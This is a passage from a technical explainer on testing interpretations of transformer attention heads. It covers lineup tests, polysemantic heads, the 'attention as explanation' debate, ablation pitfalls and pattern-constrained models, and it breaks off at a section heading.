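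For attention maps, the inspector could shuffle the weights within each row, leaving the weight on the sink in place. The shuffled map is as sharp as the original, but the shuffled weights no longer follow any rule. If the inspector looks for one particular pattern and sees it in 12 of 40 such maps, the pattern turns up by accident 30% of the time. This rate was a guess in the earlier calculation of how many accidental patterns would survive five texts.

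### Hiding the real map among 19 others

Buja and colleagues also describe a proper test, the lineup, named after the police procedure. A program generates 19 plots of null data and places the real plot among them at random. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data are no different from the null data, the chance of picking the real plot is 1/20, or 0.05.

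The viewer doesn't have to know in advance what to look for or be able to explain the choice, so the lineup suits a pattern that an inspector can see but can't yet state as a predicate. Analysts can test themselves, but only once and only before seeing the real plot, because afterwards they may recognise it. As Wickham and colleagues point out, a wrong pick doesn't show that there is no pattern, since the viewer may have missed it.

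The choice of null maps matters even more here than in a numerical test. If the other 19 maps came from random networks, anyone could pick out the trained head's map because it would be the only sharp one. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) explains that identifying the real plot shows that its data differ from the null data, but not that they differ in the way the inspector had in mind.

A better design for attention maps uses the same idea as the borrowed parse:

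1. Choose one head, and collect 200 new sentences with the same number of tokens. Divide them into ten sets of 20.
2. In each set, choose one sentence at random as the target. Draw the head's map for all 20 sentences with the same colour scale, but label every map with the words of the target sentence.
3. Have a program put the maps in random order and hide the answers.
4. Ask someone who hasn't seen this head's maps which one belongs to the words shown, and why.

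If the head attends only by position, the words contain no clue, so the viewer has a 1/20 chance of picking the right map each time. The chance of getting three or more of the ten right is then about 1.2%. A viewer who could recognise the right map 40% of the time would get at least three right in 83% of such tests.

Success would show that the head's attention depends on the words, but not that it follows grammar. The viewer might have matched a dark stripe with a comma, so the viewer's reasons are worth recording. To test whether a head links objects with their verbs, the other maps should come from sentences like "The cat slept three hours", and the target should be a sentence like "The cat chased three mice". In both, the last word is a noun and the nearest verb is the third word, but "hours" is not an object. A head that attends from any noun to the nearest verb would produce the same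 dark cell in both maps, so that cell would not help the viewer pick out the target.

The design also assumes that the inspector chose the head before collecting the new sentences. Otherwise, the inspector has to repeat the search for every null map, as Buja and colleagues did with gene data from 72 leukaemia patients. Their program searched 3,571 measurements for the view that best separated three types of the disease. They shuffled the disease labels 19 times and repeated the search each time, so the real plot and the 19 shuffled ones each showed the best view the program could find.

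Several viewers can give stronger evidence than one. If three of five independent viewers pick the real map, the probability that at least three would do so by chance is about 0.001. Buja and colleagues print the formula as the probability of at most three correct picks, but their example shows that they mean at least three.

However, viewers who see the same 20 maps aren't fully independent, and *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) notes that the calculation needs to be adjusted for this. In the extreme case, all five viewers react to the same feature, and the real map has a 1/20 chance of showing it most strongly. Five correct picks would be no more convincing than one. Giving each viewer 19 different null maps would help, because the real map would have a 1/96 chance of standing out from all 95 others.

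*Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) reports that lineups can detect real differences at least as well as a conventional test in some situations. But *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that in practice nobody would use a lineup where a conventional test is available. Once an inspector has a predicate, scoring it on thousands of sentences and comparing the result with borrowed parses is easier than running a lineup.

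Nobody seems to have published a lineup of attention maps. The design above would take one viewer perhaps an hour or two. A second viewer could also judge the ten lineups, to measure how often two people pick the same map.

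## Checking the pattern on a wider range of text

A pattern that beats every null comparison is real on the texts the inspector used, but the head may behave differently on other texts. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, and in each case the obvious description left out much of what the head did. They usually saw the first signs of this in ordinary text, but they needed other methods to work out what the heads were doing.

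### An induction head that matches sounds

One of these heads looked at first like an ordinary induction head, because it attended from a second "I'm" to the token that had followed the first. But its highest attention weight in the same text was from "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

To find out why, Luger and colleagues split the head's score for these two tokens into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe this method in detail. A separately trained network approximates the attending token's vector as a sum of features *f*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and the attended token's vector as a sum of features *g*ⱼ with strengths *b*ⱼ. The score is a product of the two vectors, so it can be multiplied out (leaving aside the division by √*d*):

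$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_j\big) + \text{remainder}$$

The matrices *W_Q* and *W_K* produce the head's queries and keys. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the features don't capture.

For "gleam", the top pair of features was one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. A literal induction head would instead pair "the current token is X" with "the token after X".

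Even when text repeats exactly, attention can have a second cause that is easy to miss. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate contributions here, although literal induction would explain the completion. The table illustrates them with made-up numbers.

| Feature of the second "Mary" | Paired with "token after Mary" | Paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" |
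|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.5 |

An inspector who reads only the map would attribute the whole score of 6.8 to the repeated name. To separate the name's effect from other causes, the inspector needs texts that repeat something other than the exact word. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another.

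Splitting one score doesn't show how the other tokens affected the weight, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which low scores on other tokens made a weight high. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores among features, in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, but each feature can span several directions instead of one.

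### One head with three behaviours

The second head was the line-width head, which attends from a line break to the previous one. It also links the pieces of split words and years, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" and from "776" to "1" in "1776".

A person would see these behaviours as unrelated, but the head might treat them alike if the tokens have similar queries and keys. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They took the token pairs for which the head produced the longest output vectors and plotted the queries, keys and outputs separately. In each plot, the pairs formed three distinct groups that matched the three behaviours. They coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, so the grouping did not depend on the colours.

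They are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic. A more direct test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this for the line-width head.

Even the description of one behaviour was partly wrong. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, and both the maps and the feature pairs suggested that the head joins the pieces of each one. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The description fails for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but those years appear often in recent text.

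This mistake is easy to make because inspectors usually look at pairs with high weights. There they can find attention that the rule doesn't predict, but not places where the rule predicts attention and there is none.

Polysemantic heads seem to be common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 have several unrelated roles. They trained networks to split each attention layer's output into features, measured how much each head contributed to each feature, and read examples of the ten features most associated with each head. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that some heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 improved results on more than one kind of translation problem when the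 researchers made them attend to the relevant words.

The 90% figure depends on how broadly a role is defined. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this word comes next by induction", each for a different word. A head with ten of these features still has only one role. Luger and colleagues similarly note that this kind of method can split copying into many features when it might be better understood as a single behaviour.

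An attention head can have several behaviours without making its output ambiguous to the rest of the model, because it can write in many directions. For example, it can write the result for a year in one direction and the result for a line break in another. A single neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

### A head named after a rare task

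The third head got its name from multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. A small group of heads attended to the correct option, mainly because a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" matched a feature for "correct answer". Kamath and colleagues warned that a label based on one prompt probably would not cover everything a head does.

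Luger and colleagues looked at one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text. Its strongest examples included no multiple-choice questions, but such questions are rare, so their absence doesn't make the first description wrong. But the head was also active when the model labelled the sentiment of a text and when it continued a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

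It was less clear whether this was one behaviour or several. The head's vectors formed a single cloud in the principal component plots, but this is only weak evidence for a single behaviour because the plots leave out most directions. The features differed from case to case, and the multiple-choice feature on the attending side never occurred with the sentiment feature on the attended side.

Luger and colleagues therefore multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave a similar result. The closest matches represented other kinds of relevant content. These features were almost at right angles in the model's own vectors, but the key matrix brought them close together, so the head responds to them in much the same way. When they ran the same test on the line-width head's feature for years, they found only other features about years.

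The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the behaviour precise enough to test on the rest of the examples. Almost any example can be made to fit "attends to relevant content", as with "attends to related words".

A general description can be tested if it is precise enough. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2, counting both from zero. Studies of narrow tasks had described this head as working against the right answer, but on ordinary web text its main role was to prevent mistaken repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head attends to the "love" already in the text and makes that word less likely to come next.

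McDougall and colleagues turned this into three conditions: the model was already predicting a word from the text, the head attended to that word, and the head lowered its score. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample met all three conditions. When they removed everything else the head did, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. By checking a wider range of text, researchers can thus replace several narrow labels with one better description, as well as split one label into several.

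### A head that avoids a country's own cities

The fourth head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". To test the idea that it picks out what doesn't belong, Luger and colleagues tried their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. In a larger test of 185 sentences, each with four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head picked out the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had picked among the five at random.

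In these sentences, a head could also find the foreign city without using the country, because that city is the odd one out among the five. A second test makes this unlikely. Luger and colleagues computed queries from short texts about one country and keys from separate texts about one city, then subtracted the average query and the average key. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the city keys averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. No list was involved, so the head must depend on the relation between the country and the city.

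These numbers also allow a better description of the head. It suppresses attention to a country's own cities and is roughly neutral towards the others, so Luger and colleagues call its behaviour same-set suppression. After softmax, this suppression looks like attraction to the foreign city. For example, if each of the four domestic cities has a score of −2 and the foreign one has a score of 0, then, ignoring other tokens, the foreign city gets 0.65 of the attention and each domestic city gets 0.09.

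The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does, even for places.

In one confusing example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Splitting the attention score into pairs of features helped explain why. The top pair was a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". The Zambia feature came from an earlier head, which attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the text, and wrote Zambia-related features into the vector for "a".

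Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text. The table shows how much attention the new word gave to "a".

| Word in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Haiku processes text from left to right, so changing a later word can't affect the vector at "a". The drop must therefore come from the new word's query. The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka fit same-set suppression. But the median of 0.27 is closer to Zambia's 0.08 than to the original 0.87, so something else about "Ivory" must also have raised its attention to "a".

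The direction is also reversed. In the test sentences, a country attended to a city that didn't fit, but here the country doing the attending is the word that doesn't fit. Luger and colleagues see both as cases of a broader behaviour that they haven't yet been able to describe.

### Different concepts in different collections

Looking at more examples doesn't help much if they all come from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT and looked at single neurons, meaning single entries in the last layer's vector for the start marker. For neuron 221, the Quora questions with the highest values were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

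Each of these patterns was convincing by itself. To see how often people find a convincing pattern, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two people to look for one in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set was random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values in a random direction | 82% | 18% |
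| At random | 14% | 38% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, so we have no reason to expect it to represent a concept. Yet the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for real neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten sentences that score highest in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Different collections also occupy different regions, so the topic changes with the collection. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

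Some patterns held in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a neuron's value, divided them into five groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The study didn't examine attention heads, and some properties of heads are more stable. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that each head's score for retrieving information stays highly consistent across documents in Qwen3-Coder-30B. But a head with a stable score can still retrieve different kinds of things in different documents, so a description like "retrieves names" may be true only of news articles.

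This matters to anyone who browses heads on Neuronpedia, because Lin and Chanin generated all of its HeadVis pages from a single collection, the Pile. The Pile combines many smaller collections, and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites this in its reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues, noting that each set of its top examples came from at least two of these collections. Two can be too few, since neuron 221 would have needed three to show all its apparent meanings.

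### Which heads count as induction heads

A head's label can also change on the same text if researchers define it differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried two measures on the 1,088 heads of five Pythia models. One is the attention a token gives to its own earlier occurrence. The other, the usual definition of induction, is the attention it gives to the token after that occurrence. The two measures led to the same label for 86.9% of heads.

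That agreement is high partly because most heads are not induction heads by either measure. The published percentages imply that the first measure labels about 27 heads as induction heads, while 100 heads pass the threshold on the second. Even if the two lists had no heads in common, the measures would still agree on 88% of the 1,088 heads. The overlap between the lists would be more informative. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of all the labels, so the choice of thresholds matters too.

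Published lists of induction heads for a single model also differ. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified 5-5, 5-8, 5-9 and 6-9 as induction heads in the smallest GPT-2. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored all 144 heads on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Of the four heads Wang and colleagues listed, only 5-5 and 6-9 scored in the top ten.

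The cut-off at ten was arbitrary. The first five heads scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the sixth only 0.47. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled six of the ten as induction heads, because the other four already had names from Wang and colleagues' study.

One of those four was head 10-7, the copy-suppression head. On repeated random tokens, the model predicts the token that followed the current one the first time, so this head presumably attends to the same place as an induction head. It then makes that token less likely, the opposite of what an induction head does, but a definition based only on attention doesn't capture this difference.

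Some recent work therefore tests copying as well. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for training examples that help induction heads form, and was less successful at finding them when it measured only where the head attends. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to be in the top 5% for both attention and copying, and finds seven such heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model has 1,024 heads, so about 51 pass each test by definition, and about 2.6 would pass both if the two scores were unrelated.

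The paper uses this strict definition to argue that ten heads it calls opinion heads are not induction heads. A strict definition makes that conclusion easier to reach because fewer heads meet it, while claims that a model has many induction heads are easier to make with a loose one. Anyone who labels a head should therefore report the measure, threshold and test text they used.

### How to sample the texts

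The following procedure takes one person a day or two for one head. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. Write down where the head should attend and where it should not. Set aside every text that helped to suggest the rule.
2. Collect 1,000 texts from each of four different sources, such as encyclopedia articles, novels, program code and conversations. Keep the sources separate.
3. Within each source, rank the texts by the largest weight the head gives to any token, ignoring the first token of the text. Divide the ranking into ten equal groups and draw ten texts at random from each. The data format that Luger and colleagues published with HeadVis already sorts texts into tenths in this way.
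4. In each of the 400 texts, mark the token that gives the largest weight and one other token chosen at random. Predict from the rule where each of them attends, and only then look.
5. Record each prediction as right, wrong or impossible to make, and report the results for each source and each tenth.
6. Search all 4,000 texts for places where the rule predicts attention, and count how often there is none. If the rule covers a range, such as years, try every value in one fixed sentence.

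The tenths matter because a rule may hold for the strongest examples and fail for the rest. The groups are the same size and contribute the same number of texts, so the average over all 100 texts also describes the source as a whole. If the rule is right in all 100, it probably fails in no more than 3% of that source. If it is right in all ten texts from a single tenth, it could still fail in up to 26% of that group.

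Kissane and colleagues did something like the sixth step for a feature that predicts "board" by induction. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where their rule applied but the feature was inactive, and read them all. "Board" was clearly the wrong prediction in these places, often because another word was a stronger candidate.

Even a sample of 400 texts has only a 33% chance of including a behaviour that a head shows in one text in 1,000. For multiple-choice questions or anything else that rare, the inspector has to search for examples or write them.

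When the wrong predictions have something in common, the inspector can add a second behaviour to the description or look for a broader rule that covers both. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises giving each head a separate name, partly because this hides how heads are related. Listing a few behaviours, with the share of each source that they account for, avoids some of this problem. The inspector should then test any revised description on new texts.

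## Testing whether the model uses the pattern

A rule can predict where a head attends in novels, news and code even if the model's output doesn't depend on that attention. To test whether it does, the inspector has to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what drives the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either quality without the other. If a film review classifier attends to "dreadful" and predicts a negative rating, the word is a plausible explanation. But if the classifier would have predicted the same rating without attending to it, the explanation isn't faithful.

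### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers and question-answering models that were mostly built on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight and used these weights to average the word vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

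They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output after deleting it. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, attention correlated at about 0.44 with the gradients and 0.34 with the effect of deletion. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.67 when they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately.

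Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model the same. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. For many other texts, they also found very different weights that changed the output by less than 0.01. But when the model predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights often changed the prediction considerably, perhaps because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

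In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the attention layer by setting an item's weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. The rescaling kept the averaged vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training. In models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents.

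That result is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. They therefore also removed items one after another until the prediction changed. In models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, removing items in order of their gradients usually changed the prediction sooner than removing them in order of attention. In models without this mixing, the attention order changed the prediction about as soon as the gradient order, or sooner.

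Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parts that learned to work together. Many different weightings of 179 words, the typical length of a film review, can average to the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

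Their simplest test was to train the same models with equal weights on all words. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting news articles. If learned attention weights barely improve a model's score on a task, it is unsurprising that other weights give the same predictions.

They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The table gives its F1 scores.

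| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Recurrent model trained to attend differently but predict the same | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights were the most useful in both tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. On a third task, recognising types of anaemia, the weights in the last row did just as well. The test measured how useful the weights were to a simpler model, so it doesn't show that the recurrent model's own predictions depended on them. Developers can also train a model's attention to look harmless while its predictions stay nearly the same.

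Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. That seems right, and a claim about what a model uses needs a faithful explanation.

The numbers from this dispute don't apply well to transformer heads. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to recurrent models, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads might behave differently. In the models they tested, everything the final layer received came through one attention layer. In a transformer, a head only adds its output to a vector that also carries information from earlier layers and other heads. Changing one head's attention weights could therefore affect the model's output less, because other heads still contribute, or more, because later heads depend on that head's output.

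The dispute was also about a different question, whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. An inspector usually wants to know whether a model needs a particular head's pattern, and can easily adapt the equal-weights test to find out. If the head is made to attend evenly to all tokens and the output stays the same, where it normally attends doesn't matter for that task.

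### Removing a head, step by step

Ablation means removing or replacing a head's contribution to see how the output changes. An ablation of a head that seems to link verbs to their subjects could go as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour that should depend on the pattern, such as preferring "sleeps" to "sleep" after a singular subject, and one that should not.
2. Run the model normally and record its scores for both verb forms. Scores are better than accuracy alone, because a head may change a preference without reversing it.
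3. Run it again on the same texts, but replace the head's output before the model adds it to the token's vector.
4. Do the same with several random sets of other heads in the same layer.
5. Compare the changes, including those in the unrelated behaviour.

The replacement for the head's output can be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 6 after a singular subject and 4 after a plural one. Suppose also that later layers subtract 5 and make the singular verb more likely than the plural if the result is positive.

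| Replacement | Result for a singular subject | Result for a plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | −5 | −5 |
| Average output (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Output from the opposite sentence | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes the model prefer the plural verb five times as strongly as it ever does normally. It also leaves the choice unchanged for plural subjects, so someone who tested only those might conclude that the head does nothing there. These errors arise because the head never outputs zero in normal use. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that replacing the head's output with its average reduces this risk. Some risk remains because this head never outputs its average, 5, either.

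A replacement taken from another text is a value the head really produces, and swapping it in shows what information the head carries. The two texts should have the same number of tokens and differ only in the property under test, as in "The cat near the door" and "The cats near the door". If they also differ in topic, the replacement changes the topic too.

The replacement also works in the other direction. The inspector runs the model on the second text and inserts the output recorded on the first, to see how far this restores the original prediction. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure the restored share as

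$$1-\frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{other}}}$$

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from those in the original run. If *D* is 2.0 for the second text and 0.5 after the insertion, the insertion has restored 75% of the original prediction. Insertion can reveal a head that ordinary ablation misses. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, but inserting one may restore it.

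All of these methods test the whole head rather than the pattern. A head that tracks subjects may also copy names, and removing it stops both. To test the pattern itself, the inspector can set to zero only the weights that satisfy the predicate and rescale the rest, as Serrano and Smith did. Removing the same amount of weight from other tokens gives a fair comparison. A drawback of rescaling is that it enlarges the weights on the remaining tokens.

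### How many heads a model can lose

Ablation of attention heads became common in 2019. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time by setting their outputs to zero. In the part of an English-to-French translation model that reads the English sentence, only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight improved it. At the 0.01 significance level they used, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance.

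Michel and colleagues then removed heads in order of estimated importance. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and a BERT model about 40% without a noticeable effect, but performance fell sharply after that. The number of heads needed also varied by layer. In most layers, a single head was enough. But when they kept only the best head in the last layer that attends from the translation to the source sentence, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

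Voita and colleagues removed far more heads by giving each one a gate that training could close and penalising open gates. In an English-to-Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence and lost only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, which suggests that inspecting maps can find heads the model relies on.

Michel and colleagues removed heads from a finished model, which could not adjust to the loss. In Voita and colleagues' study, training determined which heads to close, so the remaining heads could adapt. The Voita result therefore shows how few heads the task requires rather than how few the original model used.

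Later work suggests why so many heads are dispensable. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model that needs only about one head per hidden feature of the data. With eight heads and three features, about five heads would be unnecessary. The surplus heads make the maps noisy, and an inspector could easily find a pattern in one of these heads.

### Why an ablation can mislead

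A small effect may only mean that other heads do the same thing. The smallest model Xu studied, with 51 million parameters, had to repeat a code word from earlier in a story. Xu chose four heads in the first layer because their outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task, and found that they attended to the earlier code word. Removing them gave these results:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
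|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 |

The four separate losses add up to 0.37, but removing all four heads together caused a loss of 0.69. Someone who tested only head 3 would have concluded that its attention to the code word hardly mattered. It is therefore better to remove heads that share a pattern all together as well as one at a time. However, searching for the group whose removal does the most damage brings back the problem of multiple comparisons.

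Later layers can also compensate for a missing head. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the right word's score, and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2 points when the first is removed. The score then falls by only 1 point. The inspector can detect this by recording the later layers' outputs in a normal run and holding them fixed during the ablation. The score then falls by the full 3 points. Both measurements are useful because the 1-point drop shows how much the model loses without the head, while the 3-point drop shows how much the head normally contributes.

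A large effect can also mislead, because a head may matter only because another head uses its output. Eight heads in Pythia 1B meet Xu's threshold of 100 for a preceding-token circuit, and removing them cut the model's accuracy on an induction task from 4.05% to zero. These heads record which token came before each position, and the induction heads use that record to find the earlier occurrence of a token. The ablation therefore shows that induction depends on the preceding-token heads, but not that they perform it.

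Xu also tested the induction heads directly, identifying them by a pattern in the attention weights and then ablating them. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu selected every head that met the induction threshold of 50. The table gives the accuracy on 2,000 sequences of random tokens.

| Model | Before | Without the selected heads | Without random heads in the same layers |
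|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The result for Pythia 1B is fairly convincing. In OLMoE, removing random heads reduced accuracy more than half as much as removing the selected ones, so the pattern explains less of the effect. OLMo's accuracy was already so low that removing the selected heads only meant going from 20 correct answers to one. Xu reports a clearer result for OLMoE on ordinary web text, where removing the selected heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

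One random set of heads is not enough for comparison, because it can give a very misleading idea of what removing random heads does. In a related test with a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, removing Xu's first random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Xu did not find out why.

### Building the pattern into a new model

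Li and colleagues tested their patterns by adding them to models. They trained small transformers with six layers of eight heads and forced four heads in each layer to follow a different pattern each. The matching-token head allowed a repeated word to attend only to its own occurrences, and the same-sentence head blocked attention to other sentences. The third head always attended to the preceding token, and the fourth to the following token.

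For summaries, ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, rose from 40.50 to 41.42. For topic segmentation, F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.727. Constraining all eight heads gave slightly lower scores, 41.37 and 0.714, but these were still above the plain model's.

They also tried each combination of patterns. The third column uses a rule that excludes any sentence that repeats three consecutive words from one already chosen for the summary.

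| Patterns added | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 with the repetition rule | Segmentation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.50 | 41.07 | 0.671 |
| Matching token | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Preceding and following token | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Matching token and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

The standard deviation across training runs was 0.03 for ROUGE and 0.002 for F1, so the gains of 0.03 and 0.05 may be noise. The loss of 0.16 from the positional patterns probably isn't.

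Without the repetition rule, the matching token and same sentence patterns improved summaries only when used together. Li and colleagues suggest that the combination lets the model find sentences full of frequently repeated words. With the repetition rule, matching token alone gave most of the gain. In segmentation, it gave nearly all of the gain. How useful a pattern seems therefore depends on the task and on how the system assembles its summary.

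Part of these gains might come from restricting attention at all, rather than from these particular patterns. With four constrained heads, the model could use only 57% of the cells in its attention maps. Li and colleagues compared their models with plain transformers, but they report no comparison with arbitrary masks that block equally many cells. The positional patterns are a partial control. They allow only one cell per row and lowered the summary scores, so blocking cells does not always help. A looser arbitrary mask could still have helped.

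A better control would allow the same number of cells but put them in the wrong places. For the same-sentence pattern, the researchers could shift every sentence boundary by half a sentence. For matching tokens, they could use the links from another article of the same length. If models trained with these masks improved just as much, the improvement would not be due to the patterns themselves.

Li and colleagues controlled for model size when they added patterns to a full BERT summariser. Four extra heads per layer without patterns left ROUGE-1 almost unchanged, at 42.34 compared with 42.33. With the patterns, the score was 42.58. On a second set of news articles, the extra heads alone raised ROUGE-1 from 48.37 to 48.56, and the patterns raised it further to 48.74. The patterns therefore gave a small improvement on both datasets. But in the small models that used BERT's word vectors, constraining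 all 12 heads lowered the F1 score on a large segmentation dataset from 0.511 to 0.473.

Even with perfect controls, these experiments would not show that the original BERT model relied on the patterns. A small model may benefit from a rule that marks where words repeat, while a large pretrained one may get the same information in another way. Conversely, a new model may gain nothing from being given a pattern that the original needs, because it learns the pattern easily without help. To test the original summariser, Li and colleagues would have had to remove its attention between matching tokens and compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing the same amount of attention elsewhere. Their experiments did show that people can find useful design ideas by looking at maps.

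### What researchers now make of visible patterns

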